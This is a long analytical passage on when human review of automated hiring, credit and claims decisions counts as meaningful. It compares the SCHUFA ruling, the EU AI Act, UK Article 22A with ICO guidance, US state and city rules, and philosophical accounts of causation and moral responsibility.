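In the earlier notation, F(m) is the final outcome when the output is m. A test of the human's power checks whether the reviewer can make F(m) differ from m, while the SCHUFA test concerns how much F(m) depends on m. The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose a loan officer may approve anyone, has an hour for each file and suffers no penalty for disagreeing with the score. She has found that poor scores usually mean trouble, so she refuses nearly everyone who has one. She has both the formal power and the practical ability to change the outcome, so the bank has a good argument that a human took its decision. But because she draws strongly on the score, under SCHUFA the agency that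 produced it has also taken an automated decision, and the quality of the bank's review doesn't obviously protect the agency.

The court didn't set a threshold for "strongly". Refusal in almost all cases was enough on the facts it had. But as with the careful manager's 792 approvals, a high rate of agreement doesn't prove reliance, because lenders might refuse applicants mainly for reasons that also lower their scores.

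It is also unclear how far the ruling applies inside a single organisation. SCHUFA involved an agency and a separate lender, and the gap in step 5 arises only because each knew something the other didn't. The invented company runs the tool and employs the manager, so it could explain the whole process. The Spanish authority summarises the ruling in terms of a value passed to a third party. The Dutch government summarises it more broadly in Eerste Kamer (2025), a Dutch Senate document, saying that Article 22 applies if the decision on an application depends mainly on an automatically generated probability, even when a human takes the final decision. On that wider reading, a company couldn't avoid Article 22 by giving its reviewer more power unless she also relied less on the score.

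### Finding the decision in a process with several stages

The SCHUFA judgment placed the decision at an earlier stage than the company had. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale had explained two years earlier why the stage matters, in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), an article on Article 22 and multi-stage profiling. They argued that a process can have adequate human input overall and still decide some people's cases automatically. They also pointed out that an early automated step can rule out results that a later reviewer might have chosen.

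Suppose the invented company changes its rules so that the tool sends the 800 rejections itself and the manager sees only the 200 applicants it keeps. She reads all 200 files, interviews 60 people and hires five, often against the tool's ranking. She passes all five readings for at least some of these applicants, and the company can truthfully report that a person chose everyone it hired. But no one reviews the 800 rejected applicants, so however good the manager is, she can't hire a qualified person among them.

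The answer therefore depends on whether the company uses "the decision" to mean the choice of whom to hire, which a human made, or the rejection of one particular applicant, which the tool made. The second meaning is surely the right one for an applicant asking why she was rejected, and it is hard to see why she should lose her protection because the manager gave attention to other people. SCHUFA supports this result, and the case here is simpler because the tool's output was the last step in handling her application and no later decision-maker drew on it.

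Binns and Veale also pointed out that the same filter seriously affects an applicant it rejects but barely affects one it passes to the manager. If a filter counts as significant whenever it could harm someone, Article 22 covers all 1,000 applicants. If only actual harm counts, it covers 800, and nobody knows which 800 until the tool has run, so it is hard to design the safeguards in advance. They doubted that courts and regulators could extract clear, fair and consistent rules for many realistic processes. SCHUFA settles only part of this.

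An automated filter is less troubling when it selects people for human review than when it excludes them from review. Dutch public bodies use automated risk selection to choose, for example, which cases to investigate. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that they may do this without a specific law, provided that they have examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand and keep reassessing it. According to a letter from the Dutch government to parliament, a further condition is that the person faces consequences only after meaningful human intervention. The reviewer then sees the people the algorithm wrongly selected and can let them go, while the people it passed over have usually lost nothing.

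A person can be affected before the review, though. The Dutch draft tool acknowledges that further investigation can itself affect someone significantly. A small business that has to produce three years of receipts has suffered a consequence even if the inspector then closes the file. The selection may also influence the inspector, who knows that the system chose this business for a reason. The draft suggests mixing in some randomly chosen cases so that she can't assume every file is suspicious.

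The authority released the final tool in July 2025. Its press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), says that the tool doesn't answer when the outcome of a process is a "decision" or when a decision affects someone substantially. A company could therefore follow every suggestion in the tool for its final reviewer and still have placed her at the wrong stage of the process.

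### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act has separate rules on human oversight. Article 14 requires providers, meaning the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or sell them under their own name, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include tools for filtering job applications and for scoring individuals' credit. The stated aim of the oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

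Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Of the five readings, the two articles together cover formal power and much of practical ability. They don't require anyone to show that a particular reviewer would have caught a particular mistake, and a reviewer can be aware of automation bias and still be influenced by it.

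Article 14 sets a stricter rule for some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms, this puts two gates in the process. But if both people trust the system, they can approve a match without checking it almost as easily as one person could, so the rule still depends on how carefully they verify each match.

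Article 14 also has a different legal effect from Article 22. A hiring tool is still high-risk when a careful manager reviews its output, so human involvement is a duty under the AI Act rather than an exemption. Complying with Article 14 also doesn't show that a human took the decision under Article 22. Even if the developer builds a tool with clear explanations and a working override, the hurried manager could still approve 792 rejections in an hour. An EDPS checklist (2026) for the EU's own institutions similarly notes that data protection law and the AI Act provide for human intervention in different contexts.

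This duty does not apply yet. The obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026), written during the negotiations, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which would include the hiring tool, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council, which represents the member states, gave the changes its final approval at the end of June.

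### The proposed change to Article 22

Article 22 may also change, although this looks less likely than it did a year ago. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would have allowed a solely automated decision that was necessary for a contract, even where a human could have taken it. Because the text kept the word "solely", the problem of token reviewers would have remained. But it would have mattered less, because a lender with a clear right to automate its loan decisions has less reason to pretend that a person takes them.

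Member states appear to have resisted the proposed change to the structure of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, found that a compromise text under discussion in the Council no longer included it. The Council then agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A summary of that position, Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists several amendments to the GDPR and none to Article 22. This is weak evidence that the position leaves Article 22 unchanged, because a summary of a long legal text may omit some amendments.

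The Council's position isn't law. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has agreed its own position, and they could still revive the Commission's version. Until the two institutions adopt a new text, the 2018 wording of Article 22 applies.

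## How do British and American rules decide it?

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but Parliament has since replaced it. The new Article 22A of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026, keeps the word "solely" and now defines a solely automated decision as one that lacks "meaningful human involvement". The article also requires anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful to consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Profiling means evaluating someone by automated analysis of personal data, and the ICO treats the "fit" scores that hiring tools produce as an example.

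Parliament didn't specify how much profiling is too much. The ICO explains the duty to consider profiling by noting that it is often complex, so a reviewer may struggle to explain or challenge the result. Heavy profiling is therefore a reason to doubt that the review was meaningful. This brings British law a little closer to SCHUFA, where the EU's court looked at how strongly lenders drew on a score. But profiling is only one consideration in Britain, so a manager who uses a fit score carefully can presumably still count as meaningfully involved.

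The reform also changed the rule for significant decisions that are solely automated. The old rule prohibited them except under specific conditions. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, describes the new regime as allowing more of these decisions but requiring safeguards. According to Mondaq, the people affected have rights to be informed, to obtain meaningful human review and to challenge the outcome.

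This probably weakens the incentive to add a token reviewer. Suppose the invented company openly automates its 800 rejections, and one rejected applicant in twenty asks for a review. At two minutes each, the 40 reviews would take 80 minutes, more than the hour or so the hurried manager spent clicking. Real reviews of complaints would take longer, and the company would also have to tell applicants what it was doing, which it may not want to do. The limits on using sensitive data would still apply. The company also couldn't rely on "recognised legitimate interest", a legal basis for certain pre-approved public-interest purposes that doesn't require an organisation to assess the impact on people's rights.

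### Real influence before the decision applies

The ICO distinguishes reviewers who can really influence a decision before it takes effect, and who have the authority, discretion and competence to change it, from those who apply the system's outcome without meaningfully considering whether it is appropriate.

The hurried manager fits both descriptions. She has the authority to reverse a rejection and may have fifteen years' experience of hiring, but she applies the tool's outcome without reading it. The ICO's contrast between what one reviewer can do and what another does leaves her case open, but the ICO's examples class a rejection as solely automated when a manager with the power to reverse it has barely looked at it. In practice, the reviewer must be able to change the outcome and must also consider the case.

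The draft guidance of March 2026 lists five criteria, which it describes as non-exhaustive. They cover formal power well and practical ability less completely.

| What the reviewer should do or have | What it adds | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Review the decision at a point where this has an actual impact on the outcome | Timing | How much time she needs |
| Be able to influence the outcome | Formal power and some practical ability | Whether the influence has to be large |
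| Have discretion and authority to alter the decision | Formal power | Whether she suffers for using it |
| Have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Competence | Whether she would notice a particular mistake |
| Take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision | Actual consideration of the case | Whether she must look beyond that data |

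Reviewers should apply these criteria to every decision they make about a person. If the hiring manager spot-checks 80 of the 800 rejections, the other 720 have no meaningful human involvement, however carefully she chose the sample. The sample could still be a good way to find out how often the tool goes wrong. The ICO also wants organisations to record how the human was involved in each decision.

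The review has to come before the organisation applies the decision. One of the ICO's examples is a bank that sets credit limits automatically and has someone look at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The bank's decision lacks meaningful human involvement, even though a human may later reverse it, because the review is a remedy for a decision that was already automated.

The last criterion in the table may be too weak. In another ICO example, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. But the Dutch authority's warehouse worker was late because of a dental appointment, which clocking-in data wouldn't show. Perhaps the ICO assumes that any sensible HR manager would ask why the employee was late, but nothing in the example requires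 her to.

### Rules that a person wrote in advance

A person who designs a system doesn't count as involved in its decisions, because her work ends long before the system deals with any particular applicant. The ICO applies this to the managers and psychologists who help configure hiring tools. Someone who only types in the data doesn't count either.

Yet the ICO also gives the example of a business that decides in advance which payment cards it accepts and has software reject the others. The ICO considers that a human made this decision. The two positions are consistent only if applying a fixed rule differs from evaluating a person, and the ICO makes roughly that distinction.

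Suppose the invented company's software rejects everyone who lacks a driving licence that the job requires. The company can fairly argue that a human made this decision when she wrote the rule. Now suppose a recruiter gives adaptability a weight of 30%, and the software estimates each applicant's adaptability from written answers. The software is evaluating people, so choosing the weight doesn't make the recruiter a participant in the rejections. A rule that requires five years of "relevant" experience is harder to classify. A human chose the five years, but if the software decides which jobs were relevant, it may be making the decisive judgement.

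Nobody reviewing an application under the licence rule could change the result without breaking the rule, so the outcome test would suggest that no human took part. On the ICO's approach, a human did make the decision, but much earlier.

### Draft guidance and a code still to come

The ICO consulted on the draft until 29 May 2026 and, according to Mondaq, expected to publish a final version that summer. It seems to have missed that date, since its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising from 13 November, still lists its guidance on AI and automated decision-making as forthcoming. The report also applies the existing position to AI agents that run advertising campaigns. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*, some human involvement doesn't necessarily take a decision outside the rules,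 and meaningful oversight requires more than looking at a campaign's results afterwards.

A statutory code of practice will carry more weight than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the Information Commissioner to prepare one on AI and automated decision-making, and Mondaq reports that it is unlikely to take effect before 2027. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) describes an ICO call for evidence on AI agents, open until 20 November, that will inform the code.

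Until then, an employer has only the statute's one undefined phrase and a draft to go by. No court has to adopt the five criteria, but ignoring the draft would be risky, since breaches can lead to fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of global annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### One hiring process, different answers for different candidates

The ICO published its findings on recruitment on the same day as the draft guidance. It had engaged with over 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* gives the number as 30 and places the work between March 2025 and January 2026.

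Most of these employers thought they were using decision support. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates near the bottom, and in some cases nobody intervened at all. The scores therefore influenced the result by determining both which candidates managers looked at first and which they effectively never looked at.

In the red, amber and green case described earlier, the manager also had access to every candidate's answers, so he had formal power over all the rejections and at least some of what he needed to change them in practice. This didn't help the employer with the red rejections, because the manager only glanced at them.

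The ICO judged human involvement separately for each candidate, which can be awkward. The manager reviewed only some of the amber candidates, so two people with the same amber score could have different legal rights. Neither of them would know, and the employer might not know either unless it recorded which files he opened.

The ICO lets an employer in this position either make sure that a person is meaningfully involved in the decision about every candidate, or treat the decisions as automated and apply the safeguards. The second option seems simpler if the employer can't tell which files its managers read, because the employer can offer the safeguards to everyone.

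The ICO's example of a process that passes is demanding. A recruiter reviews all the scores, profiles and interview answers, weighs the tool's recommendations, and can consult other material such as CVs before deciding on each candidate. This is close to what the careful manager does in 27 hours.

The findings are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the employers weren't a random sample and the ICO concluded only that many were "likely" relying on solely automated decisions. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. Although the survey comes from a vendor, it suggests that the employers the ICO saw weren't isolated cases.

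The ICO's impact assessment, however, reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, said they used automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers that automated decision-making is rare because many systems keep a human involved. The recruitment findings undermine this inference. Most of the employers there also called their tools decision support, but the ICO concluded that they were making solely automated decisions. A count based on what organisations call their systems will therefore miss cases in which a human is involved but has no real influence on the decision.

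Another figure in the assessment has the same problem. Among businesses that use AI, 84% say they check its outputs and 67% report significant checking. The employers in the recruitment study could sincerely have given the same answers.

### An informed and independent reviewer

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights held, as Crick quotes it, that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee wanted an informed and independent reviewer whose view isn't simply shaped by the system's output.

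The ICO's five criteria do not include independence in this sense. A reviewer could understand the tool, have full authority and consider all the data behind the score, but see the score first and interpret everything else in light of it. She would do well on the ICO's criteria but might fail the committee's standard. The committee's standard is harder to apply, however, because someone would have to find out how she formed her view.

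The committee also wanted Parliament to strengthen the UK GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). It recommended a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and duties on everyone in the supply chain. The committee thought that powerful developers could too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Under the UK GDPR, the employer that uses a hiring tool is responsible for the decision, even if the vendor designed the dashboard that puts the green candidates at the top and lets the employer reject the red ones with a single click. The ICO has asked developers to review how they design and market these tools, but the committee wants a legal duty.

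These are recommendations. The government had two months to respond but missed the 14 November deadline. Open Rights Group complained in its *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), posted on 1 December, that no response had appeared. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also records that the deadline passed with no commitments. Both groups are campaigning for the bill, but neither has an obvious reason to misreport whether the government replied.

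### California's three conditions

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, so much of the law comes from states and cities. Their rules often start by defining which tools they cover, and a business that uses a covered tool has duties such as telling people about it.

California's regulations under its Consumer Privacy Act, which the state's privacy agency adopted in 2025, come closest to the British approach. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, and a tool does the latter when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, she must meet three conditions:

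1. She knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
2. She reviews and analyses the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
3. She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The hurried manager fails the second condition, however much authority she has, because she analyses nothing. The careful manager passes if she understands what the tool's recommendation means and considers the rest of the file.

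California's reference to other relevant information goes further than the ICO's criterion. If an HR manager in California looked only at the clocking-in data, it would be harder to argue that she was involved, since the reason for the lateness is obviously relevant to a warning. It is less clear how hard she must look for information that isn't in the file.

The third condition ties the reviewer's authority to their analysis, so it excludes both a clerk who writes excellent assessments but has to follow the score and an executive who can change any decision but reads nothing. On a natural reading, the conditions describe a single reviewer, so an employer can't satisfy them by dividing them between those two people. The Dutch draft, by contrast, allows a team to share the review when no one person has all the expertise.

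None of the three conditions directly addresses time or penalties for disagreement. But they do require an analysis, and someone with 4.5 seconds per application can't do much analysis. The conditions require less than responsiveness does, because the person doesn't have to be right or to have been capable of noticing a particular mistake.

### How much the tool displaces discretion in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain hiring and promotion tools for bias, and to notify candidates. It covers a tool whose score, classification or recommendation serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules recognise three ways in which this can happen:

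- The employer relies solely on the tool's output and considers nothing else.
- The output is one of several criteria and has more weight than any other.
- The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a human's decision.

These conditions concern how much weight the tool's output carries. The reviewer's training and authority don't matter in themselves, so the law covers a tool whose score counts for more than any other factor the reviewer considers, however good the reviewer is.

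An employer can avoid meeting the second condition by giving the tool's score the same weight as each of the other criteria. For example, the law covers the tool if its score has a weight of 28% and four other criteria have 18% each, but changing all five weights to 20% means this condition is no longer met.

Equal weights on paper also don't guarantee equal influence. Suppose the employer averages the tool's score and an interview mark, each out of 100. The interviewers give everyone between 70 and 80, while the tool's scores run from 20 to 95. An applicant with 90 from the tool and 70 from the interview averages 80, and one with 50 from the tool and 80 from the interview averages 65. The tool largely determines the ranking because its scores vary more. An auditor who wants to know how far the tool displaces discretion has to check the spread of the scores as well as the formula.

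A manager who forms an overall impression may not assign weights, and she may sincerely believe that the tool's score was a minor factor. The rule is then hard to apply for the same reason as SCHUFA, because somebody has to establish how much the output influenced her.

### Colorado and the power of the output

Colorado's 2024 act on AI applies the test of changing the outcome to the AI system rather than the human. It covers systems that make, or are a "substantial factor" in making, consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. An AI system's output is a substantial factor if it assists in making the decision and is capable of altering the outcome.

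The counterfactual here is about the machine's output. In the earlier notation, m can alter the outcome F(m) if the reviewer would have decided differently on seeing a different m. That can be true even of a very good reviewer. The careful manager may spend two minutes on an application and reach her own view, but if a "keep" recommendation would have changed her decision in a close case, the tool could alter the outcome, even though she could too.

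The Colorado definition therefore makes it much harder for a business to avoid the rules by adding a human. It also risks covering almost every tool, since few employers would pay for one that could never affect whom they hire. Whether that is a defect depends on what duties follow, because a duty to tell applicants about the tool is easier to justify under such a broad definition than a ban.

Colorado's legislature postponed the act in 2025, before its main duties applied, and has faced pressure to rewrite it. The 2024 wording is a useful example of another way to draft a threshold, but it may not describe a business's present duties.

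Applied to the two managers, the four approaches agree about the hurried one and disagree about the careful one.

| Approach | Hurried manager's rejections | Careful manager's rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22A, on the ICO's draft guidance | Solely automated | Outside the rules on automated decisions |
| California | Covered, because she analyses nothing | Not covered, if she meets the three conditions |
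| New York City | Covered, because she relies only on the output | Depends on the weight she gives the output |
| Colorado's 2024 wording | Covered | Covered, if the output could have altered her decision |

### When a health plan promises a doctor's decision

A private contract can also require a human decision. In litigation against the American health insurer Cigna over PxDx, a system it has used in reviewing claims, the plaintiffs allege that doctors spent too little time on each claim to have reviewed it properly. They also rely on the plan's promise that a medical director would make the decision, so their argument doesn't need a statute that distinguishes automated decisions from human ones.

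Suppose a doctor has full authority to approve any claim, but signs a batch of denials without opening the files. The insurer could argue that she decided them because she freely adopted the system's results under her own authority. If formal power is enough, the insurer kept its promise. A policyholder could answer that promising a *medical* director has little point unless she uses medical judgement. The policyholder's reading seems more natural, for the same reason that the Spanish authority wants a specialist to review an automated diagnosis.

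The insurer's argument is stronger when a plan never covers a particular test for a particular diagnosis. Software that rejects such a claim may be applying a fixed rule, like the business that doesn't accept certain payment cards, and a medical director might reasonably approve that rule once and let the software apply it. But if coverage depends on whether the test was necessary for a particular patient, approving a rule in advance doesn't involve any judgement about that patient.

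The insurer could have broken its promise even if the doctor would have denied the claim after reading the file. The policyholder was entitled to the doctor's decision and didn't get it, although it's less clear what he lost. He might reasonably ask for a proper review, but he would find it harder to show that the insurer owed him the money.

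## Does a reviewer who agrees with the machine make a difference?

Suppose the hiring tool gets its next 100 rejections right. The careful manager reads for more than three hours and agrees with every one, while the hurried manager approves all 100 unread. The same people get the same letters either way, so neither manager makes a difference if that means changing a result.

This is the main conceptual objection to judging reviewers by outcomes, and it becomes more serious as tools improve, because a careful reviewer then has less to correct. The natural reply, that the careful manager would have caught a mistake if the tool had made one, is mostly right. But it relies on what would have happened rather than what did, and it works better for some kinds of reviewer than for others.

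### Five reviewers

Consider five reviewers who work under the approval rule. Each has the same training, two minutes per application and no reason to fear a penalty for reversing a rejection.

- The careful agreer reads every file and approves a rejection only if she thinks it is right.
- The rubber stamp approves everything and spends the two minutes on her phone.
- The random overrider doesn't read the files either, but reverses one rejection in a hundred, which a random-number generator picks for her.
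- The deferring expert has compared the tool's past results with her own and concluded that it does better than she does for this job. She accepts its rejections without reading the files.
- The blocked reviewer works exactly like the careful agreer, but the software secretly discards her reversals.

The table applies the five readings to one correct rejection.

| Reviewer | Formal power | Practical ability | Responsiveness | Actual override | Independence |
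|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agreer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rubber stamp | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Random overrider | Yes | Yes | No | One time in a hundred | No |
| Deferring expert | Yes | Yes | Not to a single mistake | No | Yes, if the company hid the output |
| Blocked reviewer | No | No | No | No | Yes |

As with the two managers, the rubber stamp passes a test of formal power, and the careful agreer fails a test of actual override. The rubber stamp also passes a test of practical ability, because she has the time and skill to review the files but doesn't use them. The random overrider passes the override test whenever her generator picks the applicant. If 40 of 800 rejections are wrong, she will reverse 8 on average, and only 0.4 of those will be wrong rejections, so she mostly undoes correct decisions.

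Responsiveness gives the right answer for all three reviewers. It excludes the random overrider because she would reverse one rejection in a hundred whether or not it was wrong, so a mistake has no effect on what she does. It also excludes the blocked reviewer, which is correct if the aim is to protect applicants, since her good judgement does nothing for a wrongly rejected applicant.

The deferring expert is the hardest case. Suppose the tool is wrong about 2% of these applicants and she would be wrong about 5% if she decided alone. Her deference is sensible, because overriding the tool with her own decisions would produce more mistakes. But nobody will notice if a particular applicant is among the 2%. She has exercised real judgement about the tool but hasn't assessed the applicant, so she probably doesn't meet the ICO's requirement of meaningful involvement in each decision. She may still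 be responsive in a broader sense if she keeps checking the tool's results and would stop deferring when they got worse, but she would then be supervising the system rather than reviewing individual cases.

### Was her reading a cause of the rejection?

Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about a similar problem with causes. Suppose an applicant lacks the experience the job requires. The tool recommends rejecting him, and the careful manager reads his file, notices the missing experience and approves the rejection. If a phone call had kept her from reading the file, she would have approved the rejection because the tool recommended it. He would have been rejected either way, so her reading seems not to have mattered.

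Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, offered a way to resist that conclusion. On his account, one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without it. But an event can also be a cause without the result depending on it directly, provided that a chain of dependences connects the two. Here the chain has two links:

1. The manager's conclusion that the applicant was unqualified depended on her reading the file.
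2. The rejection depended on that conclusion, because if she had read the file and not reached it, she would have reversed the rejection.

Her reading therefore caused the rejection. The recommendation put the file in front of her, but it was only a backup reason for rejecting him, and she never used it. Lewis calls this pre-emption, where one cause produces an effect and thereby stops another from producing it.

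The chain doesn't help when two causes operate side by side. Suppose the company now rejects anyone whom either the tool or the manager marks for rejection, and both mark this applicant. Neither mark was needed, and neither stopped the other from working. This is symmetrical overdetermination, which Lewis declined to discuss because he had no firm opinions about it. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, reply that almost everyone else has firm opinions about it. If two fires merge and destroy a house, and each was big enough to destroy it alone, most people and most courts would count both as causes.

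Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, developed the NESS test, under which a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. The manager's mark and the company's rule were together enough to reject the applicant, but the rule without any mark was not. Her mark was therefore a cause, and so was the tool's, for the same reason. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, report that most scholars consider the test an improvement on the earlier standard account by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré.

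The test also handles the applicant in the pre-emption example. The recommendation would have been enough to reject him if the manager hadn't read the file. She did read it, so one of the conditions in that set was missing, and the recommendation wasn't a cause by that route.

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, reach similar results with equations. Let T be 1 if the tool marks the applicant for rejection, J be 1 if the manager does, and R be 1 if the company rejects him. Under the either-mark rule:

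R = 1 if T = 1 or J = 1; otherwise R = 0.

In the actual case, T and J are both 1. Changing J to 0 while T stays at 1 leaves R at 1, so the rejection doesn't depend on the manager. But Halpern and Pearl also allow a contingency, which means setting some other variable to a value it didn't have. If T is set to 0, R equals J, so the rejection does depend on her, and that makes her mark a cause.

Without some limit on which contingencies are allowed, this method would find too many causes. In the pre-emption example, the rejection depends on the manager's reading under the contingency that she had no recommendation to fall back on. But it also depends on the recommendation under the contingency that she never read the file. Halpern and Pearl want to exclude the second contingency because, roughly speaking, it interferes with the process that actually produced the rejection. Much of their formal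 definition is an attempt to state this limit precisely.

On these accounts, a reviewer's careful reading makes a difference even when she agrees with the machine. But the accounts don't give a good test of human involvement, for two reasons.

A person can be a cause of a rejection without being able to prevent it. Under the either-mark rule, the manager's mark caused the rejection, but the tool's mark was enough to reject the applicant whatever the manager did. She could add rejections but couldn't prevent any of the tool's. An employer could truthfully call her a cause of every rejection she agreed with, even though she couldn't have changed any of them.

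A rubber-stamping reviewer's click also passes all three tests, as any compulsory sign-off would. If a company's causal model includes only the machine's output, the click and the result, it won't show any difference between her and a reviewer who reads the file carefully and agrees. To distinguish them, an analyst has to include the applicant's file in the model and ask about the reading instead of the click. Halpern and Pearl stress that the same event can be a cause in one model and not in another, and they think people should argue about which model represents the situation better.

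A company could also make the human look necessary by redescribing the outcome as "a rejection that a person approved", which requires a person by definition. This is circular, because the description already contains the answer it is supposed to establish. Wright and Puppe criticise the same move in the fire example, where some writers describe the damage as destruction *by two fires* so that each fire becomes necessary.

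Lewis's passing remark about control is more useful here than any of the definitions of a cause. He says that when he controls something, the outcome depends on what he does, and what he does depends on which outcome he wants, over a fairly wide range of alternatives. The careful agreer has both kinds of dependence, because her decisions respond to the files and the outcomes respond to her decisions. The rubber stamp lacks only the second, because her click is the same whatever is in the file, and the blocked reviewer lacks only the first, because the outcomes don't respond to her decisions.

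Lewis's version needs one change before it suits reviewers. A reviewer's decision should depend on the merits of the application and not merely on what she wants. As the version stands, a manager who wants to reject everyone over fifty, and does so, has the control Lewis describes.

### Responsibility without the power to change the outcome

The blocked reviewer can't change any rejection, but it would be odd to say that she has no responsibility for approving them. Frankfurt gave the best-known argument for this reaction in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), where he attacked the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise.

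In Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and watches him make up his mind. If Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will make him decide in favour, perhaps by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, because Black would have stopped him. Frankfurt argues that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, since Black's presence doesn't help explain what Jones did.

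Frankfurt adds that a machine could take Black's place, which makes the example similar to the case of the blocked reviewer. Suppose she approves a rejection because she dislikes the applicant's surname. Saying that the software would have discarded a reversal anyway would be a poor excuse, because she didn't know that and it isn't why she approved the rejection.

Frankfurt makes a related point about threats, which matters for the idea that a reviewer must be free from penalty. Suppose a company threatens to dismiss anyone who reverses a rejection. One manager is so frightened that she approves every rejection without thinking. Another would also give in to the threat if she disagreed with a rejection, but she has read this file and already concluded that the applicant is unqualified. On Frankfurt's reasoning, the second manager is responsible for her approval and the first is not, although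 neither would have reversed the rejection. He proposes replacing the old principle with a narrower one, under which a person escapes responsibility if she acted *only* because she couldn't have done otherwise.

Critics of Frankfurt reply that Jones always has some alternative. Black needs a sign that Jones is about to decide the other way, such as a hesitation or a change in his brain. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains that this reply treats the sign itself as something Jones could have done differently, a "flicker of freedom". Frankfurt's own example of a sign is a twitch of the face. If an involuntary twitch is the only alternative left, the reply looks weak, because it is hard to see how the mere possibility of a twitch could make someone responsible for what he did.

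It is much stronger for the blocked reviewer. Black would have controlled Jones's decision, but the software controls only what happens after hers. She can still decide that the applicant deserves an interview and press "reverse". Someone who accepts the old principle can therefore hold her responsible for her approval, which she could have withheld, but not for the rejection, which she couldn't prevent. That seems the fairest description of her position. Whoever set up the software to discard reversals is much more to blame.

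Philosophers still disagree about the wider argument. *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) offers a new example designed to avoid objections from David Widerker and Robert Kane. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* maintains that such examples shouldn't persuade anyone who starts from the common-sense view that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. Regulators don't need to wait for an answer, because even if Frankfurt is entirely right, he has shown only that an outcome test can be wrong about whom to blame. If the software discards a reviewer's reversal, a qualified applicant still doesn't get an interview, and an outcome test correctly identifies that.

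### Control as response to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed in 1998 that responsibility depends on a kind of control they call guidance control, rather than on the power to do otherwise. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) summarises the two conditions for guidance control. The process that leads to a person's action must respond to reasons, at least moderately, and it must be the person's own.

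A process responds to reasons if, in a broad enough range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise strong reasons to act differently and to act on them. An agoraphobic who sees someone in the street needing help may recognise that he ought to go out and still be unable to. His phobia makes him unresponsive to a reason he understands. A reviewer who notices a mistake but can't bring herself to contradict the software is in a similar, though less extreme, position.

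Fischer and Ravizza examine the actual process by asking what it would do in other possible situations. They don't require that the person could have brought those situations about. This explains the verdict on the blocked reviewer. She decided by reading and weighing the file, and that process would have led her to press "reverse" for a better applicant. The block played no part in how she decided. This approach also answers the objection about the 100 correct rejections. The two managers produced the same letters by different processes, and only one of those processes would have led to a different decision about a different file.

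The blocked reviewer shows that a reviewer's judgement can be responsive when the outcome is not. Her judgement is responsive if she would have decided differently had the output been wrong, and the outcome is responsive if the applicant would then have kept his place. A company deciding whether to discipline her should look at her judgement, but a regulator deciding whether applicants had real protection should look at the outcome.

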